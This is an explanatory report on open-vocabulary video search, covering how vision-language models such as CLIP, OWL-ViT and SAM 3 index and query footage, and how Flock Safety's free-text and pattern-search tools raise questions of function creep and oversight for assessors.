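# Open-vocabulary video search: assessing, testing and restricting systems that have no fixed list of functions

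## How a fixed list of categories used to limit video analysis

Open-vocabulary video search lets people find things in recorded or live video by typing a description in ordinary words. Someone looking for a stolen bicycle can type "man pushing a yellow bicycle with a child seat", and the software returns the moments that match best, although nobody trained it on that combination. It relies on a vision-language model (VLM), which developers train on images and text together so that it can relate what a camera records to what a person writes. Police forces use this kind of search, and shops, workplaces and homes use the same technology.

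Earlier video analysis software let its users choose what to detect from a fixed list. The list might contain people, cars and left luggage, and the software did not report anything else. People who bought, tested and regulated these systems got used to the list, and many of their methods depend on it.

### Training a detector on a list

The older kind of system is a closed-vocabulary detector, which can report only the categories on a list fixed during training. Developers gather pictures, pay people to mark and categorize the objects in them, and then adjust the model until its output matches the labels. To detect guns, for instance, a developer needs labelled photographs of guns, and having tens of thousands or millions of them makes an accurate match more likely, according to *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision*, an article in the Texas Law Review.

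*A Survey on Open-Vocabulary Detection and Segmentation* (Zhu and Chen, 2023) describes how a typical detector processes a new image. The detector first picks out regions that might contain an object. For each region, it then computes a probability for every category on its list and for background. With a list of 80 categories, it produces 81 scores and can give no other answer. If a zebra walks past a camera whose detector lists only "person", "car" and "bag", there is no score for zebra. Detectors typically class such unfamiliar objects as background, but they can also assign them to a listed category. The law review article points out that a model trained on bicycles, with no motorcycles or scooters for contrast, may confuse all three. Some detectors have an extra "unknown" category, which lets them flag an unfamiliar object without identifying it.

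The lists were short because labelling takes so much work. Zhu and Chen count 20 categories in Pascal VOC, 80 in COCO and 1,203 in LVIS, three public collections of labelled images used to train and compare detectors. In *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) describe starting with 272 candidate categories, some of which came from asking children aged four to eight to name every object they could see. The researchers voted on the candidates, dropped those for which 5,000 examples would be hard to find, and ended with 91, of which 80 are in common use. Paid online workers then spent about 20,000 hours marking which categories appeared in 328,000 images and another 10,000 hours or so locating each object. Outlining the objects took over 22 hours per thousand, or some 55,000 hours for all 2.5 million. Together, these tasks would take one person about forty years of full-time work.

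A company adding one category to an existing product would spend far less than that. It might need only boxes around the objects, and it could start from a model someone else had trained. But it would still need pictures, labels and another round of training and testing.

### One camera, two ways of asking

Suppose a shop has a camera above its back entrance. With a closed-vocabulary detector, the manager opens a menu containing "person", "car" and "bag", ticks "person", sets the hours from ten at night to six in the morning, and gets a clip of everyone who came by. Many products also apply rules to what they detect. *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance*, Jay Stanley's 2019 report for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), listed the rules that vendors commonly sold, including alarms for someone crossing a line drawn on the picture, staying too long in one area, running, or following another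 person through a secure door on a single pass.

Suppose the manager wants to know which employees smoke by the bins, or who came in wearing a union badge. The closest category on the menu is "person", so somebody has to watch the clips.

With open-vocabulary search, the manager types "employee smoking next to the bins" or "person wearing a union badge", and the system searches the same footage from the same camera. The results may be poor, since a badge can be a few pixels wide. But the system accepts the query even if the vendor never foresaw it, and the shop does not have to request a new feature.

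### A safeguard nobody had to write

The fixed list of categories existed for technical reasons, but it also limited what people did with the cameras, partly because buyers could read it. In 2016 or early 2017, IBM offered the New York City Police Department (NYPD) an upgraded version of its video analytics software that could search for people by ethnicity. The department did not need to run the software to discover this option. Type Investigations' *IBM Used NYPD Surveillance Footage to Develop Technology* (2018) quotes the department's statement that it rejected the product because of that option.

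A readable list gave buyers the chance to refuse a category, but did not ensure that anyone would. IBM still released a product with the tags "Asian", "Black" and "White" in 2017. The New York police department says that in its earlier dealings with IBM it declined to use searches by skin tone. Rick Kjeldsen, a former IBM researcher who had worked on the New York project, disputed this account, saying that IBM would not have explored those features if the police had told it they did not want them.

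Testers could also work through the list one category at a time. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) explains why this made evaluation manageable. Developers keep back some labelled examples during training, run the finished system on them and count its errors. Since the system has one defined job, evaluators can "bound its functionality to specific use cases", and a second team with the same examples should get the same figures. Testing a detector with 80 categories takes 80 sets of pictures and produces 80 error rates, which is tedious but can be finished. However, a detector that recognised bags well in the test pictures could still miss them at the shop's back entrance on a wet night.

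New uses were also slow to develop. Using a task-specific model for another task usually means rebuilding it, as Wang and colleagues note, and IBM's work in New York shows some of what that involved. To develop searches by hair colour, facial hair and skin tone, the company needed footage of real crowds, which the NYPD supplied. IBM's researchers captured close-up images of people at subway turnstiles and met police staff to review progress. A project like this takes a budget, an agreement and a team, and members of the team may have doubts. Kjeldsen recalled that a few of them were always talking about where the work might lead. Several people therefore knew about a new use while it was being developed, although the public did not learn of this one until reporters obtained IBM's internal documents in 2018.

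### Bounded functionality and function creep

All of this rests on what can be called bounded functionality, the assumption that a system's possible uses can be listed in advance because its outputs can. But "use" is ambiguous. In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) give the example of a language model that translates messages on a social media platform. Its use could be described as "social media", "translation" or "predicting the next word", and the model looks more or less general depending on the description. They lean towards counting the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform, and call it general if the number is large. They admit that this is not fully rigorous, but it separates the two kinds of video system well enough. A detector with 80 categories can perform about 80 tasks, while an open-vocabulary search system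 can perform as many as there are descriptions to type.

The assumption was only roughly right even for the older systems, because one output can serve several purposes. The campus police at California State University, Northridge, bought IBM's software and used its filters for clothing, hair colour and skin tone to trace two suspects in a sexual assault case. Cameras running the software also covered a route that student protesters tend to take, their chief told Type Investigations, so the same filters could be used on protesters without adding a category to the list.

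This kind of drift is usually called function creep, the use of a system or its data for purposes beyond those approved. An essay published by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, gives the everyday example of a system that controls entry to a workplace and is later used to track attendance or check whether staff are wearing face masks. The essay adds that the term has no commonly agreed definition. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) proposes defining it as an "imperceptibly transformative" change in what a data-processing system is properly for, which people can dispute for that reason.

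The first word of that definition matters most for video. A new purpose used to require a new category, and the change was hard to miss inside the organisation because somebody had to order the category and pay for it. With open-vocabulary search, a user only has to type a new sentence, and the only trace may be a line in the search log, if the organisation keeps a record of who searched for what and why.

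### More capable, cheaper and easier to use

Stanley returned to the subject six years after the ACLU report, arguing in *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models* (2025) that VLMs change video analysis in three ways.

VLMs are more capable than older systems because they do not depend on a fixed list of things that someone trained them to recognise. Stanley gives the example of a zebra. An older system would need many labelled pictures of zebras, whereas a VLM might find one without ever having seen a photograph of it, because it has learned that a zebra is like a horse with stripes. The example explains the principle well, but most of the time a VLM can probably find zebras because its training images included captioned ones. According to Zhu and Chen, CLIP, an early and influential VLM, learned from 400 million images with captions, and people who post pictures of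 zebras tend to use the word "zebra" in the caption.

They are also cheaper. Stanley cites a December 2024 calculation by the technologist Simon Willison that having Google's Gemini model analyse all 68,000 pictures in a personal photo library would cost $1.68. The essay puts the cost of streamed video at roughly 10 cents an hour, or a little under $900 a year for a camera running day and night. These early figures are good only for the order of magnitude, and they cover only the cost of running a model that Google had already built. The main difference from the years of hand-labelling is that a customer pays nothing extra to add a new thing to look for.

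Open-vocabulary systems are also easier to use, because people can give instructions in everyday language instead of having to find the right tag in a menu. Stanley imagines one user typing "text me if the dog jumps on the couch" and another typing "alert me if a Black man enters the neighborhood". Both are standing queries, which are descriptions that the system keeps checking against live video, and users enter both in the same text box.

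Stanley writes for an organisation that campaigns for limits on surveillance, and the essay's most emphatic source is the chief executive of a company that sells video analytics, so both have a reason to call the change enormous. But the essay also acknowledges failures. It reports that IPVM, a firm that analyses the surveillance industry, had tested one of the new products and found some results "incredibly impressive" and others "incredibly bad". Those results describe one product as it was in early 2025. Stanley's argument requires only that the models accept any description and are right often enough for people to rely on them.

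### Searching by description before vision-language models

People could search video by description well before VLMs. In 2009, *Attribute-based people search in surveillance environments* described an IBM system that could look for bald people who had entered a certain building on a certain day in a red shirt and sunglasses. The researchers tested it on pictures from the internet, infrared images and two and a half months of video from a working surveillance installation. Ten years later, Stanley's ACLU report described several similar products. New York's police system could reportedly find a person in a red baseball cap or blue pants. Fujitsu sold software that labelled pedestrians "Suit_blue" or "T Shirt_white", and BriefCam, a product that condenses hours of footage into minutes, could show only cyclists, only women or only red cars.

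These systems worked from preset attributes, such as beard, glasses and shirt colour. Developers trained a detector for each attribute, and users combined them. For example, a list with ten colours for the upper body, ten for the lower body, and a yes or no for hat, bag, beard and glasses has 24 entries, which users can combine into 1,600 different descriptions. A tester could check all the entries, but probably not all the combinations.

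Some menu entries were also too vague for a buyer to learn much from them. The 2019 report describes anomaly detection, in which software learns from hours of ordinary footage what is normal for a scene and raises an alert when something deviates too far from it. The menu entry for this is "unusual", and nobody can list in advance everything the word will cover.

By 2019, the fixed list was already a weaker safeguard than it looked, but it still limited what users could search for. A user of the 2009 system could combine baldness, red shirts and sunglasses in any way, but could not search for a limp or a political slogan unless a developer had first trained a detector for it. The 2019 report describes searching by free description as a future capability, and gives the example of a search for nervous-looking Hispanic men in their twenties carrying briefcases. A VLM user can type that search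 in a few seconds.

Organisations relied on the fixed list in three ways. They assessed risk by going through the things a system could detect and considering how detecting each one might affect the people on camera. They audited the system by measuring how often it got each category wrong, and whether it made more errors for some groups than for others. They could also prevent some misuse simply by leaving a category out. For example, a system with no tag for ethnicity had little need for a rule against searching by it.

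## How a typed description finds a moment in video

An open-vocabulary system converts the user's sentence into a series of numbers, called an embedding, and converts pictures from the video into embeddings of the same length. It then returns the pictures whose embeddings are closest to the sentence's, instead of scoring a fixed list of categories. The method depends on a model that gives the words "yellow bicycle" and a picture of a yellow bicycle similar embeddings.

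### Learning from captions

To gather training data for OpenAI's CLIP, the early VLM mentioned above, Radford, Kim and colleagues searched the internet for captioned pictures using 500,000 words and phrases (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). The list included every word that appears at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, and they kept up to 20,000 pictures for each term. The range of search terms helps explain why CLIP can handle words that no surveillance vendor thought of.

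The researchers first trained a model to write each picture's caption. It learned slowly because it had to predict the exact words, and people can describe one picture in many ways. They then switched to the easier task of matching each picture in a large batch to its caption.

CLIP compares images with text using two networks. An image encoder turns each picture into an embedding, and a text encoder does the same for each caption. The system scales every embedding to length 1, so that only its direction matters, and measures the similarity of two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them. Because the lengths are 1, the system can calculate the cosine by multiplying the embeddings' matching numbers and adding the results. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle, and −1 means opposite directions.

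Each training batch held 32,768 pictures with their captions, which allows more than a billion pairings, of which only 32,768 are right. Training raises the similarity of the right pairs and lowers that of the wrong ones. For picture i, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is

L(i) = −log [ exp(s(i,i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i,j)/τ) ]

Here s(i,j) is the cosine similarity between picture i and caption j, and the sum runs over all captions in the batch. The temperature τ starts at 0.07, and training adjusts it. A small τ exaggerates differences between similarities. The fraction in brackets is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption, so the loss is near zero when that probability is near one. CLIP computes the same loss for matching captions to pictures, averages the two, and adjusts both encoders to reduce the average. Researchers call this contrastive training.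 The researchers tried two designs for the image encoder. Training the largest version of one of them, the vision transformer, took 12 days on 256 graphics processors.

### Scoring three crops against one sentence

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the text encoder turns "person with a yellow bicycle" into (0.8, 0.6). The system has three crops, each a small picture cut from a video frame around an object.

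| Crop | Embedding | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a yellow bicycle | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.96 |
| Person with a red bicycle | (1, 0) | 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 | 0.8 |
| Parked van | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 | 0 |

The user sees the yellow bicycle first, then the red one, then the van. If these three crops were a training batch, a temperature of 0.07 would turn the similarities into probabilities of about 91%, 9% and one in a million. The loss would be 0.10 if the caption belonged to the first crop and 2.38 if it belonged to the second, and training would change the encoders much more in the second case.

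Now the user types "delivery van", and the text encoder returns (−0.8, 0.6). The same three crops score 0, −0.8 and 0.96, so the van ranks first. Adding this category took only two typed words, with no training and no change to the crops' embeddings. Radford and colleagues describe the text encoder as a network that generates a classifier from the words it receives. A classifier made this way correctly labelled 76.2% of the images it was tested on from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. That matched a well-known earlier model trained on 1.28 million labelled examples from the collection, none of which CLIP had used.

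Two users looking for the same thing can get different results from the same footage if they word their searches differently. Some words are also ambiguous: "crane" can mean a bird or a machine, and "boxer" a dog or an athlete. Writing every category in the form "A photo of a crane" instead of "crane" raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 different phrasings added another 3.5 points.

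A similarity search also always returns a top result. If the footage had contained only the van, the search for a yellow bicycle would have returned the van, with a similarity of 0. Unless the system applies a minimum score, a page of results does not show that the footage contains what the user described.

### Comparing text with parts of a picture

CLIP makes one embedding for a whole picture, which suits a photograph of a dog better than a wide view of a car park. Radford and colleagues tested it on 515 images from surveillance cameras. It chose the right description of the scene 91.8% of the time, but only 51.1% when the options included a close but wrong description, such as one with a red car instead of a white one. When they tested whether it could detect a small feature, such as a person standing in a corner, the results were close to random.

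Open-vocabulary detectors compare the text with regions of the picture instead. OWL-ViT, which *Simple Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Vision Transformers* (2022) introduced, starts from a pair of encoders like CLIP's. The image encoder divides a picture into small square patches and computes numbers for each. It would normally pool these numbers into a single embedding, but OWL-ViT skips that step and predicts, for every patch, a box around the object there and an embedding for that object. According to *Video OWL-ViT* (2023), which extends the model to video, the next step is to take the inner product of these embeddings and those of the words. This is the same sum of products as in the bicycle example, calculated for each patch.

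OWL-ViT reached an average precision of 31.2% on LVIS categories absent from its detection training, compared with 34.6% over all categories. Average precision is higher when a detector finds more of the right objects and ranks them above false ones. The small gap suggests that most of the model's detection ability came from the captions and carried over to objects that had no labeled boxes in training.

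*Grounding DINO* (2023) treats detection as finding the region that a phrase refers to, and lets the phrase influence how the model processes the picture. In *LOVO*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) found that this approach handled whole-sentence descriptions well but was too slow for large amounts of video, because the model has to reprocess the pictures for every query. OWL-ViT's picture embeddings don't depend on the query, so a system can compute them in advance and store them, which makes fast search of an archive possible.

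### SAM 3

The user gives Meta's SAM 3 a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus", a box around an example, or both. The model's task is to outline every matching object in a picture or a video of up to 30 seconds, and to give each one an identity that it keeps from frame to frame (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025, *SAM 3*).

This took labelled images as well as captions. Meta built a collection of 5.2 million images labelled with 4 million different phrases, so the labelling that used to limit detectors is still needed. AI models did much of it by proposing and checking phrases and outlines, and people corrected the failures. In a trial on food and drink, this reduced the average time to label one phrase in one image from 90 seconds to 23.

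Many of SAM 3's training phrases deliberately described things that were not in the picture but that an earlier version of the model had outlined anyway. SAM 3 also estimates separately whether the described thing is present, and multiplies each object's score by that estimate. It can therefore return no results, unlike a plain similarity ranking, which always returns the closest matches.

Meta published a benchmark called SA-Co to test SAM 3, with 207,000 different phrases and more than 50 times as many concepts as earlier benchmarks. The main score combines how reliably a model judges whether something is present with how well it outlines what it finds. On images that three people had labelled independently, SAM 3 scored 54.1, which is 74% of the human score of 72.8. The best earlier system, a successor to OWL-ViT, scored 24.6. On LVIS, SAM 3 scored about 49 for its outlines, against 38.5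 for the best earlier result without training on that collection. Both SAM 3 and people scored lower on video. SAM 3 scored 30.3 on one set of clips, where people scored 53.1, and 50.8 on another, where people scored 71.2.

Carion and colleagues acknowledge that SAM 3 struggles with specialised terms outside its training, such as types of aircraft or medical vocabulary, especially in unusual images such as those from thermal cameras. A small number of labelled examples quickly improves this, but using them requires further training. SAM 3 also accepts only one or two attributes per phrase, so "yellow bicycle" works but "man pushing a yellow bicycle with a child seat" is too long. To handle longer requests, the researchers added a larger language model that can process images. It breaks up the request, gives SAM 3 one short phrase at a time, checks the outlines and tries again if they look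 wrong.

Following many objects also takes a lot of computing power, because each one adds to the load. A single high-end processor could follow about five objects in near real time, and 64 objects took eight processors. Meta's *SAM 3.1* reduces this load by tracking objects jointly. Meta announced in *Segment Anything Model 3* that it had released the trained model, so a vendor can build a product on it without repeating the training.

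### Building the index before anyone searches

Video search systems prepare an index, a stored, searchable collection of embeddings or captions made from the video, rather than running a large model over a month of video each time somebody types a sentence. They first choose which frames to use, since a camera may record 30 a second and neighbouring ones are nearly identical. Some systems take one frame a second. LOVO, built by Liu and colleagues, picks frames where movement in the picture changes sharply. In their experiment, this reduced its stored data from 7,976 to 2,453 megabytes with little effect on accuracy.

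The system then isolates objects within the frames. ForeSea, a research system from the chip company Qualcomm, concentrates on people. Its tracker follows each person and cuts the recording into short clips, one for each track (Park, Li and colleagues, *ForeSea*, 2026). The system crops each clip to the person, makes an embedding of it, and stores the embedding with the camera's number, the time and the person's position. It discards everything else, so a search for a burning bin would probably fail if nobody was standing near it. When the researchers indexed whole frames instead, the system did slightly better overall but worse on questions about finding a particular person.

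LOVO stores an embedding for every patch of every chosen frame, whether or not the patch shows a person. The embeddings go into a vector database, software that quickly finds the stored embeddings nearest to a given one. An ordinary database holds the frame numbers and the boxes, so the system can trace a matching embedding back to its place in the video.

LOVO embeds the query and looks for the closest stored embeddings. To save time, it groups similar embeddings in advance and searches only the groups nearest to the query, so it can miss a match in a group it skipped. On four test queries, the search took less than a tenth of a second.

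The first search is fast but crude. Given "a person in black suit, walking on the road", it keeps the person in the suit and the road but ignores how the two are related. LOVO therefore passes the best candidates to a larger model, which examines each picture together with the sentence and reorders the results. This re-checking took between 11 and 62 seconds on the same four queries, which was nearly all of the user's waiting time. The benefit depends on the query. Re-checking raised average precision (on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.80 to 0.91 for a person walking on the street, and from 0.09 to 0.29 for a red car side by side with another car in the centre of the road. It cannot recover anything that the first search left out, because the larger model receives only the candidates.

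### Searching for movement and relationships

A single picture can show that a car is red, but it takes several to show that the car has stopped. Wang and Li (2026), in *Structured Spatio-Temporal Evidence Graphs for Open-Vocabulary Object Retrieval in Videos*, argue that systems like LOVO store the wrong unit for queries about movement, because they index separate boxes from separate frames. Their system, STEG-OVR, indexes tracks, which each follow one object over time. It samples one frame a second to record appearance and five a second to follow movement. For each track, it stores an average appearance, a speed and the parts of the scene that the object passed through. For pairs of objects visible at the same time, it also stores how far apart they were and whether they moved in the same direction.

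The researchers compared the system with a search of single frames on two sets of footage, called Beach and Shibuya, with 13 queries each. For "a stopped object", average precision rose from 0.01 to 0.31 on one set and from almost nothing to 0.22 on the other. For one object following another, precision hardly changed on the first set and fell slightly on the second, because the system often loses an object and starts a new track. Still, the first ten results contained only 13% of the relevant objects on Beach and 9% on Shibuya. The gain over LOVO was modest, from 0.70 to 0.74 on a benchmark of ten queries.

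STEG-OVR also brings back a short fixed list of words for movement and relationships, such as "stopped", "near" and "following". Users can describe an object's appearance in any words, and the system treats any word not on the list as part of that appearance. Places such as "the crosswalk" work only if somebody has marked them in the camera's view. Users can type "person avoiding the security guard", but the index has no measure of avoidance. A buyer could ask the vendor of such a product for its list of relationships, as buyers used to ask for the list of categories.

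### Embeddings, captions or direct questions

Some systems store captions instead of embeddings. A model describes the video in sentences, and the user then searches that text. A system can also skip the index and give a model the video together with the question. Park and colleagues compared all three approaches on 1,041 multiple-choice questions about surveillance videos averaging about six minutes. The same video model, VideoLLaMA3, produced the answers each time.

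| Approach | Work before a search | Work for each search | What it can miss | Correct answers in tests by Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, then a video model | Embed every clip once | Find the three nearest clips and question the model about them | Clips that the first search ranks too low | 66.0% |
| Captions only | Write captions once | Question the model about the captions | Anything the captions leave out | 52.3% |
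| Direct questions | None | Question the model about the whole video | Details in frames that the model does not sample | 64.6% |

Captions did worst because the model that wrote them had left out details needed to answer the questions. With captions written by people, accuracy rose to 83.2%, but this overstates how well the method works because the researchers had created the questions from those same captions. A later search of the captions can use only the details the model included. If a caption says "man walks past the entrance", nobody can use it to find the man's badge. However, a manager or auditor can read a caption but not an embedding, so captions make it easier to check what the system has recorded about someone.

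The difference between ForeSea and direct questioning is small and depends on the kind of query. On the half of the test that combined a photograph with text, as in "When did this person enter the building?", ForeSea scored 65.4% and direct questioning 61.6%. With text alone, direct questioning was slightly ahead, at 67.7% against 66.7%. ForeSea was faster in the photograph tests, averaging 2.6 seconds per question against 3.8. Neither method located events precisely in time. The times they gave overlapped with the correct ones by only about 13%, where 100% is a perfect match.

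These videos were short enough to give to a model whole. An operator with 100 cameras and 30 days of recordings has 72,000 hours of video. At the early price that Stanley cited, about 10 cents an hour, asking one question about all of it would cost $7,200, and each further question would cost the same. With an index, the operator pays most of the cost only once. For anything longer than a few hours, the practical choice is to search an index first and then ask a model about the results.

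The photograph queries also show that users do not have to describe a person in words. Person re-identification means finding the same person in different camera views by clothing or build, without a name or a face match. A system that embeds pictures and text together can do this through the same search. *ARGOS* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that look for someone across 16 cameras, starting from a vague witness statement. The agent asks a simulated witness questions and rules out people who could not have got from one camera to another in the time available. On a scale where 1 means solving every task in the fewest possible steps, the best agents scored 0.38 when the questions were mainly about place and 0.59 when they were about time.

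### From a saved search to a standing query

A standing query is a saved description that the system compares with each new picture, whereas an archive search compares a new description with many stored pictures. CLIP's design makes standing queries easy because the system can compute a description's embedding once and reuse it for every picture, as Radford and colleagues did in their tests. When a user saves "person climbing the fence" as an alert, the system can store its embedding along with the cameras to watch, the hours and the person to notify. It then embeds each new crop and compares it with every saved description.

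An archive search can show the best matches, but an alert needs a threshold. In the bicycle example, a threshold of 0.9 would raise an alert for the yellow bicycle only, while 0.75 would include the red one. Whoever sets the threshold has to balance missed events against false alerts, and even a small error rate can produce false alerts every day. A hundred cameras that each supply one crop a second produce 8.64 million crops a day. If one crop in a million wrongly passes the threshold, staff get about nine false alerts a day, and if one in 100,000 does, they get about 86. These rates are only illustrative, and a system's actual error rate has to be measured by testing.

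Adding another standing query takes almost no extra computation. If each embedding has 512 numbers, one more description means 512 multiplications per crop, or about 51,000 a second for all 100 cameras, a tiny load for any modern computer. An organisation therefore has little computational reason to limit how many alerts its users set up.

SAM 3 can also search live video for objects that match a phrase, because it processes frames as they arrive. It delays its output by 15 frames, about half a second, so that it can drop objects it detected only briefly. It suits alerts because it estimates whether a matching object is present, but tracking every match takes far more computation than comparing embeddings.

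Standing queries do not need an archive, because the system can compare a crop with the saved descriptions and then immediately delete it. A rule that limits how long an organisation keeps its video or index therefore does not limit what the organisation can watch for live.

### A month of video from 100 cameras

The size of an index is easy to estimate. Suppose 100 cameras each supply one crop a second for 30 days:

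100 × 86,400 seconds × 30 days = 259,200,000 embeddings

If each embedding has 512 numbers of 2 bytes each, it takes 1,024 bytes, and the whole index takes about 265 gigabytes. That fits on an ordinary laptop drive. Liu and colleagues say a camera produces up to 20 gigabytes of video a day. At that rate, the same cameras would produce 60,000 gigabytes over the same period, more than 200 times the size of the index.

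The estimate depends mostly on the number of crops. A camera on a busy street may produce dozens a second, while one in a locked corridor may produce none all night. A system like LOVO that stores an embedding for every patch needs much more space, since a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels cut into squares of 32 pixels gives 1,980 embeddings. To save space, LOVO cuts each embedding into pieces, replaces each piece with the nearest of a fixed set of typical ones, and stores only which one it used. With 64 pieces and 256 typical versions of each, an embedding takes 64 bytes instead of 1,024, and the month's embeddings fit into about 17 gigabytes, with some loss of precision.

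Processing the video also takes little hardware. Liu and colleagues needed about 0.08 seconds per frame on a single gaming graphics card. At that speed, eight cards could process one frame a second from each of the 100 cameras.

Because the index is small, an organisation could easily keep it after deleting the video. The organisation could no longer view the footage or re-check results against it, but could still search the index and learn that something resembling a description had appeared on a particular camera at a particular time. A rule on deleting footage therefore has to cover the index as well.

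The system processes the footage once, before anyone knows what users will ask. It makes embeddings of everyone who walks past, including people nobody will ever search for, unless the operator keeps them out of the index. Suppose the shop from the earlier example installs such a system in February to investigate thefts. In March the manager types "person wearing a union badge", and the system searches the embeddings it made in February. Someone who inspected the processing in February would have found nothing about unions, because the system prepares the footage the same way for every query.

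## Finding out what a system can do, and what still limits it

An assessor who relies on a product's name can miss most of what people will use it for. The first task is therefore to write a capability statement, a short account of what users can ask, which footage and records the system searches, and what it returns. The statement should not depend on the product's name, and it should be specific enough that it needs rewriting if the vendor adds a function.

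Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, is best known for cameras that read licence plates, but police can now use some of its cameras to find a person from a typed description. A council that asked only whether its town still has "licence-plate readers" would truthfully be told yes, but would not learn about the search for people.

### From licence plates to typed descriptions

Since its founding in 2017, Flock has added software that records more than licence plates, cataloguing each vehicle's make, body type, colour and details such as damage or a roof rack, according to BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates*. Some of this software still needs training for each new category. Thomas (2026), writing for the company in *Understanding Flock’s Testing and Development Program*, recalls that Flock had to build a new algorithm to identify Tesla's Cybertruck when it came out.

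In August 2025 Flock Safety announced a tool that lets police search records and images in ordinary language. Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025) reported that the tool brings up a few dozen relevant images in a few seconds. *Flock FreeForm*, the product page for the company's free-text search feature, gives "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" and "dark SUV with rear bumper damage" as sample searches. Users can also set up alerts and, where the owners allow it, search cameras belonging to other agencies, businesses or neighbouring properties.

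What a user can search for depends on the device. Plate readers accept only descriptions of vehicles, such as "blue car spray-painted with yellow graffiti", and Thomas writes that they never allow searches for people. Video cameras accept descriptions of both. The cameras, which Flock sells under the name Condor, can automatically zoom in on people and vehicles, according to Jalopnik's *Surprise, Surprise*.

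A true statement about one device can therefore mislead people about the network. For years Flock told the public that its cameras "cannot recognize, identify, or track individuals", according to The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*. That may fairly describe a single plate reader, but an officer logs in to the whole network, which may include plate readers, video cameras and other people's cameras. The capability statement has to cover everything the officer can reach from that account.

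### What officers searched for

In July 2026 the technology news site 404 Media published examples of what officers had typed. Its article *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reported that police departments around the country had used Flock cameras "at least hundreds of times" to look for people. Some of these searches covered many hundreds of cameras at once. The figure does not show what share of all searches were for people.

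Many of the queries officers typed described clothing or build, such as "heavy-set male with a black and white hat". Others described what someone was doing or carrying, such as "person on skateboard". Some mentioned race or signs of political affiliation. Jalopnik quotes one for a "white woman wearing grey shirt, blonde hair, black shorts with blue and white shoes", although Flock says nobody can use the feature to search by race. The examples don't show what the system returned.

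The queries also differ in how many people they match. The description of the woman is detailed enough that it might match one person in a town on a given afternoon. 404 Media also found a search for "Person wearing orange vest and construction hat", which matches anyone on a building site. Across several hundred cameras, it could return dozens of people, nearly all unrelated to the case. The system accepts both kinds of query, so the capability statement has to cover both.

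### Flock's case for the tool

Witnesses often remember a hat or a dented bumper rather than a plate number, and without a way to search by description, someone usually has to watch hours of video. On Flock Safety's product page, an operator at the Elk Grove police department describes sometimes having to look through 6,000 results for one car, where FreeForm brings up three. This saves a lot of work if the right car is among the three, but the operator does not say whether it is. The example also involves a vehicle, so a buyer can learn little from it about searches for people.

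*From missing children to homicide suspects* (Roebuck, 2026) reports that Flock also has a public collection of more than 3,000 cases in which police used its technology to locate suspects, recover vehicles or find missing people. The collection covers Flock's products in general and includes only successes, so it doesn't show how many of the cases depended on FreeForm, how often searches led nowhere, or whether police would have solved the cases anyway. It is still reasonable to believe that the tool helps in some investigations, but a buyer who wants to know how often would need a record of all searches and their outcomes.

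### Searching without a description

In August 2026, WIRED reporters described a Flock tool, OS Investigate, that can start without a suspect. They worked from files that anyone could reach through Flock's login pages. They built a mock-up of the interface with help from an independent security researcher but never used the tool, according to Gizmodo's *Flock’s New AI Tool Does Much More Than Track License Plates*.

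The tool comes with 69 prewritten prompts, which officers can edit. The Next Web reports that 19 of them look for patterns and that 14 need no plate, name or physical description. The officer supplies a place, a period and a kind of behaviour, and the tool returns people or vehicles that fit. One prompt looks for possible witnesses by finding the vehicles seen most often in a neighbourhood over the past 14 days. Another finds vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days, which could belong to a gang of shoplifters or to ordinary shoppers. A third has the tool find people arrested more than twice in two years, map their homes and produce a detailed profile of three of them.

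The reporters could see the prompts, the search forms and the intended steps, but not the instructions that Flock gives the underlying model or any checks that run on its servers. Gizmodo notes that the form asks officers for a reason but apparently accepts any text. A server could still reject an empty or meaningless reason after the officer submits it, and the code in the browser would not show this.

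Flock told WIRED that OS Investigate was still in development with a small group of police partners and might change before a wider release. The company did not dispute the features WIRED described. It also said the tool was a separate product from its plate readers, designed to work across information that agencies already have. An assessor should record the tool's development status, because a town may not have it at all. Whether it is a separate product makes little difference, since a driver's movements are equally searchable either way.

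In September WIRED examined more of the code that Flock sends to officers' browsers and found a search for people that runs continuously. According to TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*, an officer can mark part of a city and have the video cameras there watch until someone fits a description such as "person wearing scrubs". Flock Safety advertises such alerts under the heading "Get Alerts When Your Suspect Appears". Many people wear scrubs to work, so near a hospital this alert would go off at every shift change.

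An agency that is buying the system can test it directly instead of reconstructing how it works. It can ask for a test account, search with its own descriptions, set up an alert and see whether the server rejects a request when the reason field is blank. It can also ask the vendor to state in writing which checks run on the server.

### Three functions behind one search box

A network like Flock's combines functions that depend on different data, and the capability statement should describe them separately.

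Visual search needs images, or an index made from them.

Movement search compares places and times. To find cars that visited three shops in three days, a system needs only a list of plates with the location and time of each reading. It can do this after all the images have been deleted, and a better vision model would help only by misreading fewer plates. Flock collects plate readings on its own servers and lets police search them nationwide. As Stanley points out, even the police chief of a very small town can therefore follow cars across the country. Stanley (2025) reports in *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police* that by July 2025 the company had also begun to look for suspicious patterns in those movements.

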